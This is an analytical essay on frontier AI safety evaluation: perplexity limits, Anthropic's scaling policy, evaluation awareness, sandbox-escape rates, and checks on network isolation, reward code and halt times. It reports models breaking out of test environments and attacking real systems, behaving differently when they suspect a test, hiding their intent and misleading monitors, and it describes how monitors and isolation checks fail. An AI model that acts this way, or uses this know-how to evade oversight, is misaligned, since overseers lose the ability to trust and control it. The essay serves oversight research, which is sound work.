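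Developers could also manipulate the score. Stein-Perlman thinks it would be easy to make a model's perplexity worse while barely reducing its useful abilities. For example, a developer could multiply every probability by 0.9 and spread the remaining tenth evenly over all tokens. The model would rank the tokens in the same order, but its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.1, five times the width of Pachocki's window. An inspector with access to the model could probably detect such a crude trick. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage is easy but considers perplexity harder to game than most alternatives.

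### General ability is not danger

Perplexity averages over everything in the text, so it may hardly change even if a model becomes much more dangerous in one field. If 0.1% of the test text concerns hacking, and the model's log-perplexity on that part falls from 1.0 to 0.5, the overall log-perplexity falls by only 0.0005. Perplexity also can't distinguish a model that obeys its operators from one that deceives them. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) proposes instead testing whether models complete tasks, respect limits on their access and behave safely in isolated environments.

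The pretraining score is incomplete even as a measure of general ability, because it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining score but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz makes the same point about GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which scored about the same despite being almost three years apart.

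Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. Among reasoning models with published weights, ability at a fixed perplexity rose about half as fast (35% to 75%) as the best models' ability. The result was similar whether perplexity was measured on code, web pages or other text. If it also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress. A company that couldn't improve its pretraining would probably put more effort into the later stages of training, so the slowdown could be even smaller.

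In December, Anthropic's chief science officer discussed the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published the company's pretraining curve and praised the measure as a research tool, but described drawbacks to basing limits on it. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also use a pause in pretraining to find better training methods, then advance quickly once the pause ended.

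These objections count against using perplexity as the only trigger for a full evaluation. A low score could still be one trigger, provided that a second test on the finished model catches gains from later training.

### A limit without a number

Pachocki offered his window as a forecast of when new abilities might appear, not as the first limit. On November 30, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman repeated the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They suggested basing the first threshold on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, pointed out that they didn't specify where the limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the post "a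 fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

OpenAI presented the proposal as a starting point for discussion. Choosing the limit will be difficult. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity. So the companies would have to pick a limit without knowing what a model just below it could do.

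They would also have to agree on when to lift it. Pachocki's example of a suitable milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to continue. He would rather limit companies' computing power or delay their releases.

Altman and Brockman want shared rules partly so that cautious companies don't fall behind, and they say OpenAI's pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". A rule without a number can't protect cautious companies, because nobody could show that a competitor had broken it.

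## Anthropic's tests that models outgrew or recognised

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, started with the kind of specific rule that OpenAI's proposal lacks. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 tied stricter safeguards to the results of tests chosen in advance. The current version names no test that decides whether a model is dangerous. Newer models score too high for the old tests to rule out danger, and they often identify a situation as a possible test.

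### What a low score once allowed

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the basic set, and ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and against theft of a model's weights. If a model did badly on automated biology tests, Anthropic could conclude that it was too weak to help anyone make a weapon and leave it at ASL-2. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) mentions the early precautions of using 1% of compute to draw out a model's abilities and keeping a sixfold buffer below the danger level.

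Such a test can help show that a model is too weak to be dangerous, as a biology quiz could for GPT-3, but it can't show that a model is dangerous. Suppose 10% of models could help a novice make a biological weapon, and 99% of those score high on a biology quiz. If only 5% of harmless models score high, a low score cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 0.1%. Once 95% of harmless models score high too, a high score raises that chance only to 10.4%, and hardly any new model will score low.

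Anthropic (2026) described this problem in February, when it announced version 3.0 of the policy. Its models did well on most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the scores weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company had supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

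### How the policy changed

| Version | How Anthropic judges whether a model is near a danger threshold |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Tests specified in advance |
| 2.0, October 2024 | A case that the model is "sufficiently far" from the threshold, using tests that can change |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A broader argument about risk, published in a report every three to six months |

Anthropic gave sensible reasons for dropping the fixed tests in 2024. The tests could miss new risks or flag a model well before it was dangerous, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. But outsiders lost a list they could check the company's decisions against.

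Anthropic also made the consequences of crossing a threshold less firm. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do on its own from what it recommended for the whole industry. The company argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

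According to its system cards, Anthropic considered all its automated tests of AI research ability close to saturation by the winter of 2025–26. It also asked staff how much the model sped up their work. Among heavy users, the median answer was a twofold speedup and the mean was more than threefold.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists three kinds of unpublished evidence behind Anthropic's February 2026 risk report: internal tests of AI research, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey. METR (2026) judged that the survey results provided little evidence about the overall risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and its own earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys unreliably. In METR's view, the risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

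Even an accurate survey of researchers' productivity wouldn't measure the rate of progress. Doubling productivity doesn't necessarily double that rate, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. If the rate of progress grew with the square root of productivity, doubling productivity would raise it by only 41%, and productivity would have to quadruple to double it.

Anthropic can assess models that aren't its most capable by comparing them with a model it has already assessed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, reported that the model was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had already assessed as very low. The card also reported finding no new worrying behaviour. This approach resembles the EU code's relief for models similar to one already assessed, and it's a good use of cheap benchmarks.

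The comparison also carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment. In its later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low". It had become less certain after disclosures about how its models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

### The threshold for AI-accelerated research

For AI research, the policy now sets a threshold on the speed of progress. Anthropic counts it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration". The second condition requires the company to "observe or expect" AI abilities to improve at twice the rate they would without much help from AI, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. If effective training scale normally grew ninefold in a year, at double the rate it would grow 81-fold, or two years' growth in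 one.

In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold doesn't cover cases where AI's help only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. It acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

To measure how fast models improve, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Automated benchmarks are therefore still useful here, but they no longer rule out a danger.

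In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

METR also carried out its own investigation at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held some 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The benchmark results alone were less clear:

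| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The first two ranges include the threshold of two, so the scores can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. The lower figure in the last row might mean that earlier scores understated Anthropic's models, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

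*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the rate of progress has doubled, other causes would have raised it by only about 20%.

Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. Data from internal models raised the estimate of acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. A regulator that tested only released models might therefore miss the acceleration.

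On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall progress. The system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, said that this model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

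Counting expected progress makes sense for an early warning, because waiting for a full year of doubled progress would delay the warning by a year. But the policy already included expected progress in August, when the private estimate was just below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* on November 6 that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it.

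A standard could reduce this delay by counting the threshold as crossed once the company can no longer rule out that a model has crossed it, as OpenAI has done for some models. As with OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, the response should also be clear in advance. Anthropic's policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If the company bases its finding on future models, it is unclear whether that duty has begun.

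### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness causes a different problem from saturation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well for that reason, so a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. This awareness rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Some models searched for files with names such as `grader.py` and reasoned about what the grader wanted.

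Models don't always say when they suspect they are being tested. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Testers who relied on what the model wrote would have wrongly concluded that awareness had fallen.

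Anthropic therefore also looks for suspicion in a model's internal activity. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. Written comments about testing had risen by about 30% since Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the card, attributes this rise more to additional refusals and new ways of phrasing them than to a large change in the model's reasoning.

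In December 2026, AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, though it was not necessarily sure each time. AISI was testing the model's behaviour rather than its capabilities. The 80% for Opus 4.6 measured how often a model correctly identified an evaluation, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

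The 96% figure would be less worrying if the model were just as suspicious in ordinary use, because it would then have little basis for behaving differently in tests. A good test result is less trustworthy the more the model's suspicion drops outside tests.

### How much the sandbox results show

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5.2 would stay inside a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain a model's actions. It deliberately weakened the sandbox and counted the scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security reported the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026):

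| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The two newer models are effectively tied. Even with 1,000 scenarios for each, the margin of error on the difference between them would be about 1.5 percentage points. The drop from 39% is far too large to be due to chance, but it could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests or both.

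A worst case shows how much suspicion could hide. Suppose Mythos 5.2 suspected a test in 96% of the sandbox scenarios, as it did in AISI's separate evaluation, and never broke out when it did. All its violations would then come from the other 4% of scenarios, and to reach 3.1% overall, it would have to break out in about 78% of those. Its behaviour in real use would depend on how often it suspected a test there:

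| Suspects a test in real use | Would break out in similar real situations |
|---|---|
| 96% of the time | 3.1% |
| 90% | 8% |
| 50% | 39% |
| 10% | 70% |

If suspicion made no difference to its behaviour, the rate would be 3.1% in every row. The test result fits either case.

Suspicion of being tested probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, including Opus 5.5, yet Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate of violations. This is only modest evidence, because Opus 5.5 may have been suspicious without saying so. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, but acknowledged that the model's suspicion makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

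### What quick tests can still catch

These problems mostly make good results less trustworthy. Cheap tests can still show that a new version is worse than the last one, even when they can't show that either is safe. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most alignment measures but was slightly more likely to misbehave when an operator gave it harmful instructions or when the start of its answer was written for it. It was also a little more likely to discourage or lecture users.

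Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Awareness tends to improve behaviour, so the regressions are probably real, but some improvements could come from the extra awareness. A developer that compares two versions should therefore report how often each voiced this awareness.

Failures remain informative because a model that misbehaves when it suspects someone is watching will probably do so at least as often when it doesn't. The 39% for Mythos 5 was therefore a clear warning, however aware the model was of being tested. The exception is that a model may take risks it would otherwise avoid if it believes nothing around it is real. In some of the 2026 break-ins during tests, models that had been told they were in a simulation attacked real systems. Testers should investigate such a failure, but it may overstate how often the model would attack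 a target it believed was real.

Saturated knowledge tests are still useful in a similar way. If a developer removes dangerous biology from a model's training data, a drop from 95% to 40% on an old quiz would be a quick sign that the removal had worked, provided the model wasn't just refusing to answer.

### Making tests harder to recognise

One way to make a test realistic is to use real work. Before Anthropic let staff use Mythos Preview as an agent inside the company, it held the model back for 24 hours while a team ran about 12 quick assessments in parallel. In one, the team replayed a week of prompts that staff had given to coding agents and monitored what the model did. Other assessments checked whether it would try to copy out its own weights or deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities.

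This gate used cheap checks before internal use, when a failed check could still prevent harm. Replayed prompts probably look more natural than scenarios that testers invent. But ordinary work seldom creates conditions that strongly encourage misbehaviour, so a week of it may contain few situations that would reveal a rare fault.

Invented scenarios can include more temptation, but small details reveal that they are tests. In April 2026, AISI described putting an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A developer could run a similar check on every new test environment by asking an agent to find out where it is and who built it. If the agent succeeds, the developer should remove the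 clues before trusting any good result from that environment.

Testers can also use white-box steering, in which they find the model's internal activity associated with suspecting a test, suppress it and run the same scenarios again. If violations rise from 3% to 30%, for example, the original result depended heavily on suspicion. The result is more convincing if the rate stays at 3%, though the testers may have suppressed only part of the suspicion. Steering can also disturb other behaviour, so testers need to repeat the scenarios with equally strong but unrelated changes to the model's internal activity.

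Steering, which Anthropic used on Mythos Preview, requires access to a model's internal activity, which outside evaluators often lack. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without deeper access, governments and other outsiders may soon find it hard to verify rigorous claims about loss of control. The most useful additions to a release standard would be the violation rate with and without steering, and the share of cases where the model suspects it is being tested, both in the test and in a sample of real use.

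## Checks on the training and testing set-up

An engineer can find out in seconds whether a test machine is connected to the internet by trying to reach an outside server from it. The result doesn't depend on whether the model detects signs that it is being tested. A program can also record what text a scoring script receives, or measure how long a job takes to stop.

Cheap automated checks give much firmer answers about the training and testing set-up than about a model's behaviour. A model that gives 300 clean answers might still fail one time in a hundred, but a network route is either open or closed, and one successful connection proves that it is open. Yet in 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that faults in their set-ups had gone unnoticed during testing or training.

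### Sealed tests that were online

Anthropic measures hacking ability partly with exercises in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from another machine on a private network. Irregular, an outside evaluation company, built some of the environments. The instructions told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and reports that neither knew about the open connection.

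Anthropic started looking for such faults on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. By the next day, it had found three incidents in which models had gained access to real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. In August, while gathering records for METR, it found a fourth, from January. So the fault had existed in at least some tests for about six months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either.

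The first search covered 141,006 test runs, and the three incidents involved six of them. An auditor who read a random 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of picking any of those six. A connection test would have flagged every run with an open connection, including runs where the model did no harm.

Anthropic wrote that validating every internet route beforehand would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. That is a cautious way to put it. The models went through an open path, so a simple test before each run would almost certainly have exposed the fault, provided that it ran on the machines the model could use. The same test on the computer that launched the exercise might have found nothing. A basic version could look like this:

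```
for route in [web address, numeric address, name lookup]:
    try to reach our own outside server by this route
    if it answers: cancel the run and alert a person
```

An occasional planted fault would show whether the alarm works.

Other simple checks would also have helped. A quick lookup would have revealed that the fictional target company in one exercise shared its name with a real website. In two of the incidents, the model turned to the internet after failing to reach its intended target. Running a known solution before testing the model would show whether an exercise can be completed.

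Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers of unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation before every evaluation and confirm that each exercise is solvable. Testers also have to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". The old wording described the environment incorrectly, by stating that the model had no access.

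### Routes that a connection test misses

Three other incidents that year would have been harder to prevent with such a test:

| Incident | How the model got online | Would a simple connection test have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, four incidents, January to July | An open path left by mistake | Almost certainly |
| OpenAI, July | A previously unknown flaw in the isolation | Probably not, because the environment seemed sealed |
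| UK AI Security Institute, reported in August | The testers had turned internet access on | No, because the connection was intended |
| OpenAI, September 20 | A faulty setting for looking up web addresses | Only if the test tried that route |

In the September case, an agent training on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through the name-lookup service. A script that only tried to open a web page could have marked that environment as passing.

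Even a perfect connection test doesn't measure how the model behaves. Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been sealed. But it might then have taken longer to learn how its models behave when they reach real systems. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. By September, it had concluded that the models had also disregarded evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly. Its tests before release had given no indication of misbehaviour this severe. In a simulated reconstruction, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

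Monitors of a model's behaviour can be misled by what the model writes. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the incidents, those that reviewed a model's written reasoning after the fact missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, which led them to conclude that nobody was being harmed. A model's writing cannot change the result of a connection test.

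Anthropic also used a cheap check to search its records more widely. Software scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (just under 2%) that the software flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding all four is encouraging, but the true miss rate could be as high as 53%, at 95% confidence. Anthropic already knew what those four looked like, so they were an easier test than unknown incidents would be.

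### Reward code that saw the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of cheating or deception. During reinforcement learning, a program called reward code scores the model's output, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. Normally the program should score only what the model does or answers:

```
score(answer)                # intended
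score(reasoning + answer)    # mistake
```

With the second line, the model can learn to write reasoning that earns a high score, whether or not that reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers penalised "bad thoughts" to see what would happen. Most of the misbehaviour continued, and the models learned to hide their intent.

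Anthropic later trained on its model's reasoning by accident. In its August 2026 post, it reports that this happened in "a fraction of runs", without giving a percentage, and traces the leak to several misconfigurations in its training software. In April, it froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and rebuilt the software. Rewards and environments now have to follow an agreed specification, and Anthropic added technical safeguards against exposing the reasoning. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for many kinds of fault, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after they were fixed.

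In May, OpenAI disclosed that the same kind of accident had affected some of its models, though not GPT-5.5. It found no clear sign that the affected models' reasoning had become harder to monitor, but couldn't rule out effects that are difficult to measure. OpenAI (2026) said it was improving its real-time detection of such grading and the internal checks meant to catch it before deployment.

This fault is much easier to find in the software than in the model, because the reward code's input is ordinary data that another program can inspect. If training has taught the model to disguise its reasoning, a test that relies on that reasoning may miss the fault.

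For example, a developer could insert a random marker such as `K7Q2` into the reasoning during a trial run, then search the reward code's input for it. This would catch the mistake in the example above. It would miss a set-up in which another model summarises the reasoning and passes on the summary without the marker. It would also miss a reward that falls as the combined length of the reasoning and answer grows. In that case, no words from the reasoning reach the reward code, but training still influences how the model reasons. Like CrowdStrike's validator, the check is limited by its developers' assumptions about what might go wrong.

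People can also overrule correct warnings. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for longer. Reviewers need some discretion over whether a task encourages cheating, which can be a matter of judgement. They need much less when a marker turns up in the reward code's input or a sealed machine reaches the internet. A standard could require staff to find the cause of such a warning, fix it and rerun the check before clearing the warning.

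### Offline training and a 35-second halt

OpenAI has turned several lessons from its own incidents into requirements. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the rules that the company published in November. Cheap checks can confirm part of each requirement:

| Requirement | What a cheap check can confirm | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
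| No live internet in frontier training | Known routes are closed | Routes nobody has thought of |
| Continual testing of containment | The tests ran, and earlier escape routes are still closed | Attacks that the testers didn't try |
| Model output stops within 35 seconds of a halt order | How long a practice halt takes | Whether anyone gives the order in time |
| Written safety documents | The documents exist and are up to date | Whether the argument is sound |

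For the second requirement, OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of the training environment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. This testing is closer to a full evaluation of the environment than to a cheap check, but its findings can improve the cheap checks. Engineers can close each new route a model finds and add it to the list that the connection test tries before every run.

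Monitoring also takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the amount at roughly 20% of that used to run the models being monitored. A connection test takes almost none, so it is worth running even if monitoring would probably catch the same fault later.

The 35 seconds begin when someone orders a halt, so they don't include the time needed to notice a problem. On September 20, OpenAI's monitoring detected the agent's outside contact within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. But the agent kept running for two and a half hours (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*). Under a rule OpenAI had announced in August, staff were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, which would have ended the run after about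 50 minutes.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated, and added two independent layers of blocking. Its system now halts a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, so staff can't lose hours deciding what to do. A connection that the monitoring misses would not trigger the halt.

The halt goes through a system called Control Room, which cuts off a model's output without researchers having to build a stop button into each program. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers every research job that runs a model, and it stops the output if the system itself fails. A breakdown should therefore be obvious at once, unlike the failure of Equifax's traffic monitor.

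A practice halt on a harmless job would confirm that halting takes 35 seconds. It would be more useful to open a connection on purpose and measure the time until the model's output stops, because that includes the monitor's delay. If the monitor takes 15 minutes to detect the connection, cutting the halt from 35 seconds to zero shortens the total by less than 4%.

### A connection test in a safety case

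A simplified safety case for one of OpenAI's training runs could contain these claims and evidence:

> **The training run will not harm outside systems.**
>
> 1. The model can't reach the internet. *Evidence: the network blocks all traffic by default, connection tests passed, and strong models failed to break out.*
> 2. If it does get online, monitoring will notice quickly. *Evidence: monitoring detected connections that testers had opened on purpose.*
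> 3. Once monitoring notices, the job will stop before it does serious harm. *Evidence: timed practice halts.*

The connection tests support only the first claim, and they can't establish it alone. A passed test shows only that the model couldn't use the routes the script tried. The default block covers routes that nobody listed, and the attempts to break out test whether the block works. If the developer drops the block or the break-out attempts because the connection tests keep passing, the case for the claim becomes weaker even though the test results look just as good.

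A safety case also has to show whether its layers can fail together. Suppose isolation fails in one of every 1,000 runs and monitoring misses 5% of connections. If the two failures are independent, each run has a one in 20,000 chance of an unnoticed connection. If whatever opens the connection also disables the monitor, the chance is one in 1,000. Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal this, so testers need to break one layer and check whether the next still works.

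According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a safety case covers a system only "in a given context". That context changes a great deal when OpenAI moves a model from research to staff use, because the model then gets access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code so that it can do real work. Passing every connection test for a year during training would then be almost irrelevant. The safety case for staff use has to rest mainly on how the model behaves, on classifiers that block dangerous requests and on monitoring.

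OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of ability. That difficulty applies much less to the set-up of a test environment. Developers could meet a demanding standard for the parts of a safety case that cover set-up now, even while the parts about behaviour remain uncertain.

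### Who should verify the set-up

Using an outside tester doesn't guarantee that a test is set up correctly. Irregular was independent of Anthropic, but it built the environment that had the fault. When two organisations share a test, both should run the connection check, because each may assume the other has done it.

Outside investigators can be given deeper access, as METR has been for its investigation of the four incidents. METR can examine transcripts from well beyond the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, also wrote their own reports on OpenAI's July breakout. Such investigations can explain a failure, but they take far too long to complete before every test run.

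Routine checks of the set-up are easier to hand to outsiders. An inspector could own the outside server that the connection test tries to reach, and would then see any contact from a sealed environment without needing access to the model or the test tasks. If the server receives no contact, the environment may be properly sealed, or nobody may have run the test. The developer should therefore log each run, and send the server a scheduled message from a machine that is meant to be online to show that the server is working. The inspector could also choose the time of a practice halt without warning the staff who have to respond.

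Reward code is harder to inspect because it contains trade secrets. An inspector could supply the random markers and receive only the detector's results, but would have to trust that the developer had run the detector on the real training software. Reading the code at the developer's offices would provide stronger evidence but reveal more secrets. A reasonable compromise would be to use the markers on every major run and inspect the code once or twice a year.

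*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments help build a field of third-party reviewers and consider using safety cases to judge compliance with future rules. OpenAI said in August that it intended to involve outside organisations as its approach developed. Checking a network connection mainly requires ordinary security engineering, so regulators could draw on many more firms than the few that can evaluate a frontier model's behaviour. The regulator should choose the firm, or at least approve any change, so that a developer can't replace an inspector for reporting an open connection.
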